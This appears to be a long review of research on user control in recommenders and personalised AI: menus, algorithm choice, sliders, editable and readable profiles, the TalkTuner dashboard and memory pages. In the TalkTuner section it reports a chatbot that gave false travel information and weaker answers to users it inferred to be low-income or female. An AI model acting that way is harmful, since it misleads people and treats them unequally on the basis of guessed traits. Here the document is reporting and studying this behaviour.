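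Findlater and McGrenere based the task on 20 weeks of records of an office assistant's work in Word. They disguised the commands as cities, drinks and occupations so that nobody could benefit from knowing Word. Students saw the name of an item on the screen and had to find it in the menus. They made the same 200 selections twice with each type of menu, and could arrange the adaptable one only in the break between the two rounds. The table gives the average times for the second round.

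| Menu | Seconds, all 27 students | Seconds, the 22 who customized | Students who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, ideal for the task | 307 | 302 | 4 |
| Adaptable | 319 | 301 | 15 |
| Adaptive | 332 | 327 | 8 |

Students who arranged their own menu worked about as fast with it as with the ideal menu, and about 8 per cent faster than with the adaptive menu. The other five students either changed nothing or seemed not to understand what to do. Four of them were among the nine students who got the adaptable menu before the other two menus, so they may not have seen the point of putting common items at the top. A follow-up in Findlater's thesis, *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004), found no significant effect of earlier experience on willingness to customize, but it had little statistical power.

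Arranging the menus took 142 seconds on average. The adaptable menu saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive one, so a user would need nearly 1,100 selections, or about five months at the office assistant's pace, to recover the time. Time saved therefore can't explain why so many students preferred the adaptable menu. Sixteen of them thought it was the most efficient, although it was never significantly faster than the static one.

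The result also depends on people learning the positions of menu items, which an adaptive menu changes. Six students complained about this inconsistency. A feed has no positions to learn, because the user doesn't know what will be in it. Adaptation can help even with menus. Findlater and McGrenere cite an experiment by Greenberg and Witten in which people found names in a telephone directory faster when the menus adapted to put frequent names within easier reach.

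### Choosing an algorithm on MovieLens

A recommender is harder to adjust than a menu because the user is looking for something they haven't thought of yet. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when people can replace the whole algorithm. In November 2014, the film site MovieLens launched a new version that randomly assigned each returning user one of three algorithms and showed a short notice pointing out the control for switching.

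The algorithms in the control had the names of characters in role-playing games. The Peasant relied on average ratings and was described as "non-personalized". The Warrior recommended films similar to ones the user had rated highly. The Wizard used matrix factorization, which represents each user and each film as a list of numbers (here 50) learned from everyone's ratings. The Warrior and the Wizard had the same description, "based on ratings". Users could also switch to a fourth algorithm, the Bard, which used their preferences among groups of films.

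By the end of March 2015, 748 of the 3,005 users had switched algorithms at least once, and 539 of those 748 (72 per cent) had settled on a different one from the one they started with. That percentage is little evidence by itself that users valued having a choice, because 75 per cent would have ended up on a different algorithm if they had clicked through the four options and stopped at random.

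The pattern of choices is better evidence. Most people who switched ended up with the Wizard or the Warrior, whichever algorithm they had started with. Users could read that the Peasant was not personalized, so they may have rejected it for its description. They had no such information about the Warrior and the Wizard, yet somewhat more of them chose the Wizard. Either they could see a difference in the recommended films or they preferred the name.

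Most users experimented briefly and then left the setting alone. Half of those who switched did so for the first time within ten minutes, and half made no more than three changes in total. One user made 7,296, nearly two thirds of all the changes in the study. Within a session, people typically looked at only one page between changes. Most users therefore needed only a few minutes' effort to get a setting that lasted.

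The benefit is less clear. Of the users who switched, 83 per cent signed in again at least a week later, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that switching may not have caused this difference, since active users are more likely to try a new feature. The random assignment gives a cleaner test of whether the algorithm affected retention. Among people who never switched, those who started with the Peasant were just as likely to keep using the site as those who started with the Wizard. If the difference between these algorithms didn't affect whether people came back, switching between them probably didn't have a large effect either.

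Everyone in the study could switch, so without a comparison group the experiment can't show that offering a choice made anyone better off. It does show that a substantial minority of committed users wanted something other than what they had been assigned. These users had typically belonged to the site for four and a half years and rated over 350 films.

The researchers also tried to predict which algorithm each user would choose, as a system that infers preferences would have to do. A user's number of ratings, the variety of films they had rated and the age of their account did not predict the choice. More people chose the Wizard than the Warrior, even though the Warrior did better on one of the usual offline tests, which measured how often a film the user had recently rated appeared among the first 24 recommendations. The switch therefore gave MovieLens information about users' preferences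 that it had failed to infer.

The value of that information depends on why the choices were unpredictable. Some users may have had real preferences that a few summary statistics couldn't capture, and a better model might find them. Others may have liked two algorithms about equally and picked one for no particular reason, in which case a wrong prediction would do no harm. Asking people to choose again a few months later, with the algorithms' names shuffled, would have helped to tell these groups apart.

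### More popular or more recent?

MovieLens didn't rank films by predicted rating alone. For each algorithm, it also gave some weight to how many people had rated the film in the past year:

score = 0.9·rank(predicted rating) + 0.1·rank(popularity)

The rank is 1 for the highest film on the site and 0 for the lowest. Suppose an obscure film has a rank of 0.95 for its predicted rating and 0.20 for popularity, while a well-known one has 0.90 on both. With a weight of 0.9 on predicted rating and 0.1 on popularity, the obscure film scores 0.875 and the well-known one 0.90, so the well-known film comes first. With no weight on popularity, the order would be reversed. The site had evidence that some weight on popularity made people more satisfied on average, but that doesn't mean 0.1 suits everyone.

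In *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* (2015), Harper and colleagues let people adjust how popular and how recent their recommended films were, using buttons labeled only "left" and "right". According to Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska's summary in *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2024), people rated the lists they had tuned more positively, and no single setting worked equally well for everyone. But participants rated the buttons poorly for ease of use.

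This study addresses the question more directly than the switching study because it measured whether the lists improved. The neutral labels also make the result more convincing. Someone who presses "more popular" may like the new list because it is supposed to contain popular films, while someone who presses "left" can judge the list only by its films. The labels don't rule out a placebo effect like the one Vaccaro and colleagues found, though.

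Whether a company can replace such a control with a better default depends on how much people's settings differ. If everyone had moved the popularity setting in the same direction by about the same amount, MovieLens could have changed the default and dropped the buttons. When people move it in different directions, no single default can replace the buttons, but a system that learned each person's taste for obscure films might.

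### More control, more work

Two adjustments are easy to manage, but researchers have built much more elaborate controls. Parra and Brusilovsky, in *User-controllable Personalization* (2015), tested SetFusion, which recommends talks at academic conferences by combining three sources: how similar a paper is to those the user has marked, how many other people have bookmarked it, and how often other researchers cite its authors. Users set the weight of each source with a slider. A diagram of overlapping ellipses shows which sources recommended which papers, and users can click an area to filter the list.

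Forty people, most of them researchers or doctoral students, used SetFusion to choose papers from one conference and an ordinary ranked list to choose papers from another. The list drew on the same three sources as SetFusion, but with fixed weights. Thirty-six people preferred SetFusion and the other four liked both. Sixty per cent thought the ordinary list took more effort, and 17.5 per cent thought SetFusion did.

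But people didn't find better papers with SetFusion. They bookmarked 15.6 papers on average with it and 16.0 with the list. These counts could hardly have differed, because the instructions asked for at least 15 bookmarks and most people seem to have stopped soon after that. The average ratings could have differed more, but they were 2.46 out of 5 with SetFusion and 2.48 with the list.

SetFusion did better on a measure of how near the top the relevant papers appeared. Parra and Brusilovsky are cautious about this result because it compares one fixed list with the many lists a user can produce by moving sliders. People also said they understood the recommendations better, but a diagram of the sources might well achieve this without sliders.

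The time participants took is another reason for doubt. Those who used the ordinary list second finished in 7.7 minutes, while those who used SetFusion second took 14.9. Parra and Brusilovsky interpret the extra time as engagement, since the slower group also reported more satisfaction and a stronger wish to use the system again. That is plausible, because people may enjoy exploring. But they spent nearly twice as long to find papers of about the same quality, and a researcher preparing for a conference might prefer to finish sooner.

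Jin, Cardoso and Verbert (2017), in *How Do Different Levels of User Control Affect Cognitive Load*, measured the effort directly. They recruited 90 Spotify users through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and had each try three versions of a music recommender. In the simplest version, users could only sort the recommended songs. The second also let them choose the artists, songs or genres that the recommendations started from, and the third also let them set a weight for each of these. After each version, participants rated 20 songs and filled in a standard questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, on mental effort, frustration and similar burdens.

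Each of three groups of 30 used a different algorithm. In the table, the first number is the burden and the second is a score based on how people rated the songs.

| Algorithm starts from | Sorting only | Plus choice of starting points | Plus weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's top artists, songs and genres | 31 / 2.08 | 46 / 2.95 | 57 / 3.49 |
| Artists the user follows | 30 / 2.41 | 39 / 2.92 | 50 / 3.54 |
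| Both | 34 / 2.59 | 46 / 3.21 | 52 / 3.27 |

People with more control rated the songs higher but had to do more work. The first column is a weak baseline, though, because sorting can't add new songs, and Jin and colleagues suggest that starting points people couldn't change may explain its poor ratings. Most of the improvement could therefore come from letting people fix a bad starting point. The group that used both kinds of data began with the best list, and adding the weights raised their song score by only 0.06.

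Even when participants had every control, they used the simplest ones most. More than half of their actions involved sorting or rating songs, while 12 to 21 per cent involved the weights.

In a larger experiment, more control did not always mean more effort. In *Effects of personal characteristics in control-oriented user interfaces for music recommender systems*, Jin, Tintarev and colleagues (2019) assigned 240 people to eight versions of a similar recommender, one for every combination of three controls. Having control over only the starting points or only the weights increased the burden and reduced the share of songs people liked. When people had both controls, they liked more songs and the burden was no higher.

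The study's design may be partly responsible for the odd finding that one control did harm and two did good. To keep the screens alike, Jin and colleagues left the missing controls visible but greyed out, so someone with one working control saw several others that they couldn't use. They acknowledge that this may have affected the burden people reported, and might explain why adding controls didn't raise it. Each version also had only about 30 participants. The 2017 experiment was stronger in that each person tried all three versions, but people who see a simple screen and a complicated one in the same half hour may exaggerate the difference.

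### Do experts gain more?

Such controls may best suit people who know a lot about the subject. Parra and Brusilovsky cite research on a system that recommends ways of saving energy, in which knowledgeable users were more satisfied with more control and beginners with less. Jin, Cardoso and Verbert also concluded that people with experience of recommenders were the ones who wanted the most advanced controls, because 91 per cent of those who wanted them had such experience. However, nearly 87 per cent of all their participants were familiar with recommenders, so this figure is very weak evidence for their conclusion.

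The 2019 experiment tested the idea more directly by using a questionnaire to measure musical sophistication, meaning how well people can engage with music. More sophisticated listeners liked more of the recommended songs, but they didn't benefit more than others from having more control. In the SetFusion study, native English speakers used the sliders and diagram about half as much as other participants did. Parra and Brusilovsky speculate that native speakers could skim the titles quickly and didn't need the help. If so, some people use controls because judging the items is hard, and expertise would make the controls less useful.

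### Knowing which way to turn the dial

A common objection to all these controls is that people may know something is wrong with their recommendations without knowing which adjustment would fix it. Someone bored with their film list might need more obscure films, newer ones, a wider mix, or better ones. A "diversity" slider helps only if the user can connect their boredom to a lack of diversity.

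Dokoupil and colleagues point out that the numbers on such sliders have no meaning of their own. A shopper who sets a maximum price of €50 knows what will happen, but a user who sets diversity to 50 per cent can't know in advance what the recommendations will look like. Users can only compare a setting with the previous one, or with the weight on another criterion.

They therefore compared four ways of asking users what they wanted. The 121 paid participants received film recommendations in six rounds and could adjust the balance between relevance, diversity and novelty after each round. One group used sliders. A second used sliders that looked the same but secretly gave relevance more weight than the user had chosen, because people in an earlier study had asked for too much diversity and novelty. A third distributed virtual coins among the three goals, and a fourth chose "less", "slightly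 less", "same", "slightly more" or "more" for each goal.

The last design is easy to understand, but it has consequences that users might not expect. Each request for "more" of a quality doubles its weight. Suppose relevance has 50 per cent of the total weight, diversity 30 and novelty 20, and a user asks for more diversity twice. If the weights always add up to 100 per cent, diversity rises to 63 per cent and relevance falls to 26, so the user's taste counts for about half as much as before, although they asked only for more diversity.

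People used three of the four designs about equally effectively but felt differently about them. Dokoupil and colleagues found a trade-off between how usable a design seemed and how well it captured what people wanted, and no design was clearly best.

Users tend to choose films that are less novel and less diverse than their own settings call for, which suggests that people misjudge what they want. The researchers started from this finding, and their own data show something similar. On a scale where higher means more varied, the adjustable lists scored 0.957 and the films people picked from them scored 0.931. But an ordinary list built only for relevance showed the same kind of drop, from 0.881 to 0.857. The films people picked from the adjustable lists were still more varied than the ordinary list as a whole.

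People may also have good reason to choose familiar films from a varied list. The instructions asked them to select films they would consider watching that night, and someone can want a wide choice and then pick a comedy because it is late. If a system treated each pick as a correction to the setting, it would gradually remove the variety the person had asked for.

Another reply to the objection is that people don't have to know what they need if they can recognize it. MovieLens users could try the Wizard, look at one page of films and switch back. Harper's buttons had no meaningful labels, but people still arrived at lists they preferred. Trial and error works when the effect is immediate and easy to judge, but much less well for a news feed, where a reader would have to follow the news for some time before noticing what a setting had left out.

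For news, it may help to let readers choose a purpose instead of setting quantities. For *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (2019), Harambam, Bountouridis and colleagues held four focus groups with 21 Dutch news readers and showed them a mock-up of a news site. Readers could choose among algorithms with technical descriptions or among three characters: the Explorer for news from unfamiliar areas, the Diplomat for news from the other side of the political divide, and the Wizard for surprises. Readers saw the choice as a way of trying something new, and one found the characters "more inviting than those technical ones".

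Sliders for reordering a finished list were the least popular option. Some readers confused them with the sliders in their profile, which suggests that sensible controls can become hard to use when they share a page.

Harambam and colleagues acknowledge that talking about a control differs from using one, so approval in a focus group doesn't show that people would use it. The articles in the mock-up contained only placeholder text, so nobody could judge whether the Diplomat's choices were worth reading. One reader said, "I wouldn't make such an effort to change all such settings". Another thought the controls would give only an illusion of influence, because the business would still depend on collecting personal data.

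Users who can type a request don't have to pick the right slider, and in the small study by Carroll and colleagues, film enthusiasts were more satisfied when they could type one. But a bored user still has to work out what to type, and if they type "something different", the system has to infer which kind of difference they mean.

### What were the controls competing with?

The case for a control depends on how good the recommendations would have been without it, and most of these experiments compared controls with weak alternatives. Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive menu chose items by a simple rule based on how recently and frequently they were used. The SetFusion study compared its system with a list that used the same weights for everyone, and two of the list's three sources weren't personalized. In the 2017 music experiment, the version with the least control couldn't change its songs.

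MovieLens had stronger algorithms, including matrix factorization, which was the state of the art in 2015, at least among methods that learn from many users' ratings. Some people who had it still switched to another algorithm. Dokoupil and colleagues also used a learned model and updated it after every round, but it was based only on the films a participant picked at the start and during a session of about 15 minutes. A commercial recommender may have years of data on someone's behaviour.

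Twitter's ranking was that kind of system, and the participants in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* were less satisfied when they could use only one of its two feeds. This is probably the best evidence that a choice can benefit users even when the learned model is strong. But these participants were already used to switching between feeds, so they may have been less satisfied partly because they lost a familiar option.

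Better models will probably reduce the value of some of these controls. A preference for obscure films shows up in what people watch, so a system with enough evidence should be able to set the popularity weight for each user. It could also mix the Warrior's suggestions with the Wizard's and learn which ones a person prefers. A control has a more lasting advantage when someone wants to depart from their past behaviour, for example to read less about politics. None of the film, music or conference experiments tested this. Most asked people to find things they liked in a single session, a task that suits inference well.

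Short sessions also make it hard to distinguish a lasting benefit from the appeal of something new. Ekstrand and colleagues followed users for up to five months but had no comparison group. The experiments that compared versions with and without a user control ended the same day they began.

A more decisive test would give a new setting to a random half of a platform's users and ask everyone, months later, how satisfied they were with what they had seen. The test would need many more people if few used the setting. Suppose the setting improves satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations for people who use it. If everyone offered the setting used it, about 390 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If only 5 per cent used it, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations, and the same chance would require about 157,000 people per group.

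A large platform could run that experiment, but a university laboratory couldn't. Instead, researchers usually ask every participant to use the control. This shows whether the control can help people who use it, but not whether it helps the people who would find it on their own.

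## What happens when people can see and edit the system's model of them?

Sliders and buttons change what a recommender shows, but they don't let users see what it has inferred about them. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001) that people should be able to see these inferences and where they came from. If users can also correct the inferences, the system has a scrutable user model.

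Kay gives the example of Jane, whose electronic newspaper, Mynews, selects stories to match her predicted interests. Jane might wonder why Mynews classifies her as interested in Flipper films, which are about a dolphin. To explain this, Mynews must store both the value, here a strong interest in such films, and the evidence for it, perhaps that Jane rated several of them highly and ordered others online. Jane should then be able to find out how the value affects her headlines, and how to change it.

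Suppose Mynews shows Jane stories on any topic with at least 5 points. Flipper films have 8, because her two good ratings added 1 point each and her three orders added 2 each. If she ordered the films for a nephew, she can strike out the orders, which leaves 2 points, and the stories stop. She doesn't have to claim that she dislikes Flipper, and the system can still learn from what she reads next. Muting the word "Flipper" would also stop the stories, but Mynews would still treat the orders as evidence that she likes other children's films.

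Jane's correction combines inference with control, since the system builds the model and she changes only what it got wrong. Kay wanted this mainly because she thought users should feel in control, but she also cited the 1995 European data protection directive, which required personal data to be available in an "intelligible form" along with its source.

### Three versions of Tutor

People first have to find the model and understand it. Kay and Czarkowski tested whether they could, using Tutor, a teaching website that added or removed passages to suit each student. Its user model consisted entirely of students' answers to a few questions, such as whether they wanted to learn the material or revise it, and Tutor inferred nothing further. The model should have been easy to understand, since the students had supplied everything in it.

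Czarkowski and Kay report in *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* that 113 students registered for a field trial of the first version of Tutor. Twenty-nine per cent explored the adaptation, and 27 per cent of that group, about nine students, checked what Tutor had included or left out. Tutor showed them where it had omitted text but not what the text said. Some students also didn't realize they could change their answers later. The second version addressed these problems, but users in a further test still couldn't work out how Tutor had adapted the lessons or how to control it, so Czarkowski and Kay completely redesigned the explanations.

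In the third version, each adapted page had a link labelled "How was this page adapted to you?" It opened a list of the answers that had affected the page, and from there students could open a copy with the added passages in green and the omitted ones in red. Five people tried it, each playing the same fictional student. All five understood that the student's answers determined what the lesson contained, and three could use the coloured copy to get the version they wanted. A fourth understood the colours but couldn't find how to get back to the questions. The fifth didn't notice the explanation until late in the test, and instead changed an answer, returned to the lesson and looked for differences. This revealed the added text but not what Tutor had left out.

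The link itself caused the most trouble. Three of the five participants needed help to find it, and another saw the explanation only because of a browser fault. Czarkowski and Kay suggested a short tutorial, but noted that it would help only the students who took it. A study of five people can reveal a design problem but can't measure how common it is.

### Do people's edits help?

Understanding a profile doesn't guarantee that editing it will help. *User Involvement in Automatic Filtering* (Wærn, 2004) examined how editing by hand interacted with automatic learning in ConCall, a system that filtered conference announcements. ConCall matched each announcement against a user's profile and used that person's relevance judgements to improve the profile (Brusilovsky and Tasso, *Preface to Special Issue on User Modeling for Web Information Retrieval*, 2004). *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News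 Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) reports that edits could improve a poor or incomplete profile but typically damaged a good one, and that people couldn't tell good profiles from bad ones.

A related conference paper, Rudström and Wærn's *Can readers understand their profiles?*, found that filtering improved when users set up a profile at the start, and that the benefit remained after the system had learned from their feedback. Users' later changes to the learned profile did not improve filtering. Their ratings of a profile also did not correlate with how well it filtered.

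Ahn and colleagues thought delay might be the problem, because users of Wærn's system didn't see the effect of an edit until the next batch arrived. They built YourNews, which updated its recommendations immediately. For each news topic, it took the 100 most heavily weighted words from the articles a person had read and ranked new articles by their similarity to that list. The words appeared beside the news, with the most important in the largest type. Users could remove a word with one click, restore it or add their own.

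Ten graduate students used YourNews to research two assigned subjects, school security and food contamination. Each student had an editable profile for one subject and a hidden profile for the other. In two sessions, they collected passages for a report, and the researchers checked how many passages were relevant and how many of the main events the passages covered.

| Result | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
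|---|---|---|
| Collected items that were relevant | 87% | 75% |
| Main events covered, school security | 78% | 71% |
| Main events covered, food contamination | 75% | 60% |

The recommendations were also worse with the editable profile. In the school security group, two students changed nothing, and at least 94 per cent of their top 20 recommendations were relevant. One student removed fifteen words and added one, and only 30 per cent of that student's were relevant. Across the five students in this group, each edit was associated with a drop of about 4 percentage points in relevance. Without the student who made sixteen changes, the drop was about 2 points per edit, though that leaves only four people.

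This pattern alone can't show that editing made the recommendations worse, because people with bad recommendations have more reason to edit. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because the subject each student researched with each version was chosen at random, though only ten students took part.

Removing words seemed to do more harm than adding them. A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose an article's score is the sum of the weights of the profile words it contains, with "school" weighted 3 and "police" weighted 2. A report of a school shooting that contains both words scores 5, and an article about school lunches that contains only "school" scores 3. If a student deletes "police" as too general, both articles score 3. The student was right that "police" describes the subject poorly, but together with "school" it ranked the shooting report above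 the lunch article.

Ahn and colleagues offer two explanations. Students may have been unable to tell when the recommendations were getting worse, so they learned little from the immediate feedback. They may also have deleted words to remove stories they had already read, since YourNews often put repetitive articles at the top. The measure still counted articles that repeated known facts as relevant, so it could have penalized a sensible edit. But students with the editable profile also covered fewer of the main events, which is hard to explain if their edits brought up fresh news.

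The experiment didn't test the situation in which editing should help most, when people correct the system's mistakes about their own tastes. The researchers assigned the topics, and none of the students had a particular interest in them. The students had to guess which words would retrieve the right articles, which takes technical knowledge of the system. Jane doesn't need that knowledge to say that the dolphin films were for her nephew.

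Editing search terms can also help. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Koenemann and Belkin in which people did 15 per cent better when they could see and change the terms a search system proposed to add to their query.

### Profiles in plain sentences

A list of a hundred weighted words is hard to judge partly because few of the words mean much alone. *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) presents a recommender that describes its user model in sentences. It learns which combinations of tags a person likes, then fills in templates such as "You don't like A unless B", with a film as an example. In a standard test without any edits, it performed about as well as collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from other people's ratings. Users can remove parts of the sentences but can't write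 their own.

Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed letting people write whatever they liked in their profiles. One language model would summarize a person's history in a profile short enough to read and edit, and another would recommend items based only on that profile. In their example, someone who liked *The Shawshank Redemption* gets a profile that mentions prison films, and the system recommends *The Green Mile* and *Felon*. When the person deletes the mention of prison films and adds "more refined romantic comedies", the system recommends *Roman Holiday*.

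If the recommender relies solely on the summary for information about a person, it can't also use a hidden profile of them. But a short summary leaves things out, and a long one takes more effort to check. A company may also want to keep its current recommender. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) describes an editable text profile that developers can attach to an existing collaborative filtering model. If that model still influences the ranking, though, the profile doesn't show users everything that affects their recommendations.

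Readable profiles seem to reduce accuracy very little. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and finds that most studies report accuracy that matches, or sometimes exceeds, that of existing systems. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) repeats one of these studies. On Amazon film reviews, a model that read a text profile predicted ratings with a typical error of 0.95 stars, compared with 0.93 for matrix factorization. The two methods ranked films about equally well.

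But when Mamie and van den Bergh edited the profiles, the rankings hardly changed. After they replaced a taste for romantic comedies with a taste for crime and mystery, the predicted ratings of crime films rose by 0.09 stars and those of romance films by 0.06, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The share of crime films in the top 50 went from 28 to 30 per cent.

The model had learned something close to

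predicted rating(u, x) ≈ a(u) + b(x)

where a(u) is how generously user u tends to rate and b(x) is how well people like film x. With a formula like this, changing the profile changes a(u), which moves every film up or down together and leaves their order alone. Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that editing controls "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended".

They attribute this to the training data, which included only films that each person had chosen and reviewed. Without examples of films that didn't suit a user, training did little to teach the model which films match which profiles. The accuracy test had the same weakness, because the model ranked only films the person had already chosen. In a harder test, models had to pick out one film a person had liked from a list that also included 99 films they had never reviewed. The profile model with film descriptions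 did no better than chance. A list of the most popular films did better, and matrix factorization trained to rank films did better still. So a readable profile can match an opaque one on a standard test even when the recommender barely uses the profile's information about taste. Mamie and van den Bergh expect that training the model to rank films, with mismatched examples included, would make edits more meaningful.

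Zhou and colleagues tested two systems that do respond to edits, though one responded the wrong way. They added a sentence to a film profile asking for more or less of something, such as mystery films or films in which a dog dies. Then they measured how often a film with that feature ranked above one without it. One system had a language model score each film, and the other ranked films by how close their descriptions were in meaning to the profile.

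| Edit to the profile | Language model scores films | Closeness in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for more | +4.8 percentage points | +6.4 points |
| Asks for less | −2.7 points | +4.7 points |

With the second system, asking to see less of something produced more of it. The system probably responded to the subject of the new sentence and gave little weight to the word "not". A profile that mentions dying dogs is closer in meaning to films about dying dogs than one that doesn't, even if it says the user dislikes them.

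Even the better system reduced unwanted films only slightly. Zhou and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and current ones may do better. But the models had only titles and short descriptions, which rarely reveal details such as whether a dog dies. They took the correct answers from a website where viewers vote on such questions. An on/off filter based on those votes would have removed every film the test counted as unwanted, so this coarse control would have served the user better than the editable profile.

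Editable text has nevertheless reached very large platforms. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) reports that users rated about 88.5 per cent of the interests in Meta's profiles as accurate. It also reports that edits in Instagram's Your Algorithm override later inferences, though the list doesn't show everything the recommender has learned.

### A chatbot's guess about its user

A chatbot can form an internal representation of its user without writing anything down. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such representations in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model, and built a dashboard called TalkTuner. Beside the chat, it shows the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage.

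The researchers read the model's guesses about users with linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations (its internal numbers) as input. To train the probes, they had language models write thousands of conversations involving imaginary users with known attributes, and the probes learned to predict those attributes. When a real user sends a message, TalkTuner adds an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and the probe classifies the activations at the end of that sentence.

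Users can also pin an attribute. TalkTuner then changes the activations in ten of the model's layers:

new activations = old activations + N·v

Here v is a direction associated with the attribute, for example being male, and N is the strength, which the researchers set to 8. This technique is called activation steering. To test it, they asked 30 questions per attribute, generated an answer to each under two opposite settings, and had GPT-4 judge which answer fitted which user. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing.

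A probe's reading doesn't by itself show that the attribute affects what a model does. When Mamie and van den Bergh steered their film recommender from romance towards crime, a probe's estimate of the probability that the profile belonged to a crime fan rose from 6 per cent to nearly 100. Yet the average rank of crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. Chen and colleagues have better evidence of such an effect because their changes altered the chatbot's answers.

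Some of these changes were unwelcome. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. So a low-income user who corrects the dashboard could get false information.

Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried TalkTuner. After six turns of conversation, its inferences about age, gender and education were correct 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were correct 70 per cent of the time for men and 59 per cent for women. Seeing an incorrect inference could still help users understand the chatbot's behaviour. One man saw that it had classified him as a woman, which explained why it kept recommending dresses.

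Nearly half of the participants discovered biased answers by changing the settings. When one set socioeconomic status to low, the system shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another, a woman who also got better answers that way, said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". The dashboard let her work around the bias only by misstating her gender, and it did nothing for people who never opened it. It may be most useful for showing developers what to fix.

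Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, but most liked having the controls. Participants rated their wish to use the controls 6 out of 7 on average. Five preferred the buttons to writing prompts. One didn't want to type "a super long prompt with all my information over and over again".

### Conclusions drawn from old chats

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied how people react to conclusions a system draws from months of conversation. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool that extracted facts and used them to infer things about each person's identity, interests, habits, relationships and so on. As in Kay's design, participants could trace a conclusion to its evidence, in this case the messages behind it. Each participant rated up to twelve conclusions. They chose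 half, and the tool added the ones it ranked as most sensitive.

Participants rated 77 per cent of the 215 conclusions as accurate and their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average. They were more often curious than upset. These results are probably slightly too favourable, since people who are uneasy about such analysis are less likely to volunteer their chat histories. Even among these volunteers, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion.

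Their discomfort had two main sources. In 22 cases, the tool's conclusion was wrong. For example, it treated details from a job advertisement that one person had pasted in as facts about that person, and it mistook another's single request for a habit. In 15 cases, people were uncomfortable because the tool was right, usually about emotional difficulties, matters of identity that could expose them to discrimination, or unpublished research.

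People wanted to correct or remove false conclusions, but some were content for the system to keep a true one as long as it limited who could use it. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used a conclusion to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to take actions. Kay's design lets Jane change Mynews's model of her. These participants also wanted to control who could use a correct conclusion, and a delete button is only a crude way to do that.

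The tool belonged to the researchers, so correcting a conclusion in it wouldn't have changed ChatGPT's answers. It showed what a language model could infer from someone's chats, which isn't necessarily what ChatGPT had inferred.

### What a memory page leaves out

Monteiro and colleagues note that current platforms have memory pages where users can read and delete what the assistant has stored about them. ChatGPT's saved memories, for instance, are short summaries of details from past conversations. If the assistant adds a stored note to the model's input, deleting the note removes it from later inputs, so users can control whether it affects later answers.

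A memory page can show what a user said without showing what the model inferred from it. In an example from Monteiro and colleagues, a woman asks an assistant to help her write to her manager for sick leave. The assistant could store that request, and a model could also infer from it her position at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health. None of these inferences has to appear on the memory page. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment suggests that such unwritten inferences can affect answers, since ChatGPT's wording varied with the party that a user's opinions implied. The memory page would have listed those opinions but not the implied party, so a user who checked it would have had no entry for the party to correct.

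Deleting a note can also fail because the assistant infers the same thing again. Suppose someone deletes "has two children" because they are tired of suggestions for family holidays. A week later they ask for a beach trip that ends before school starts, and the assistant suggests a hotel with a children's pool. Adding a note such as "I usually travel without my children" would probably work better, because it gives the assistant information instead of removing it. This fits Rudström and Wærn's finding that people improved their filters by describing their interests at the start but not by editing what the system had learned.

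A company could test whether a memory entry matters by asking the assistant the same question with the entry, without it, and with an entry that states the opposite. It would need to repeat each version several times, because a chatbot's answers can vary even when nothing has changed. If the answers are similar across all three versions, the entry has no effect on that question. If the opposite entry changes the answer but deletion doesn't, the assistant may be getting the information from somewhere else or assuming it by default. The company should then warn users on the memory page that deleting an entry may not stop the assistant from acting on that information.

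## How can a language model be given a dial, and does the dial beat guessing?

A setting in a recommender can change one weight in a sum, but a language model has no such sum to adjust. It writes an answer one token at a time by calculating how likely each possible next token is, and none of the numbers involved is labeled "formal" or "cheap". To offer a dial that sets how strongly some quality appears in the answers, a developer first has to connect the dial's position to the text the model produces.

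### Four places to attach a dial

The simplest dial adds an instruction to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The developer writes a sentence for each position, such as "Answer in a formal tone", and the app adds the matching sentence before every message. A tone menu in a commercial assistant can work this way. A finer version puts a number in the prompt, for example "formality: 2/7", and relies on the model to interpret it.

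Training can give such numbers a more definite meaning. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, started from a collection of conversations in which people had scored each response for qualities such as humour, creativity and toxicity. They trained one model to predict seven of these scores, on a scale from 0 to 9, and used it to label about 349,000 more conversations. Then they trained the main model to write each response from the request and the scores together, by minimizing

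loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | v, x, earlier tokens)

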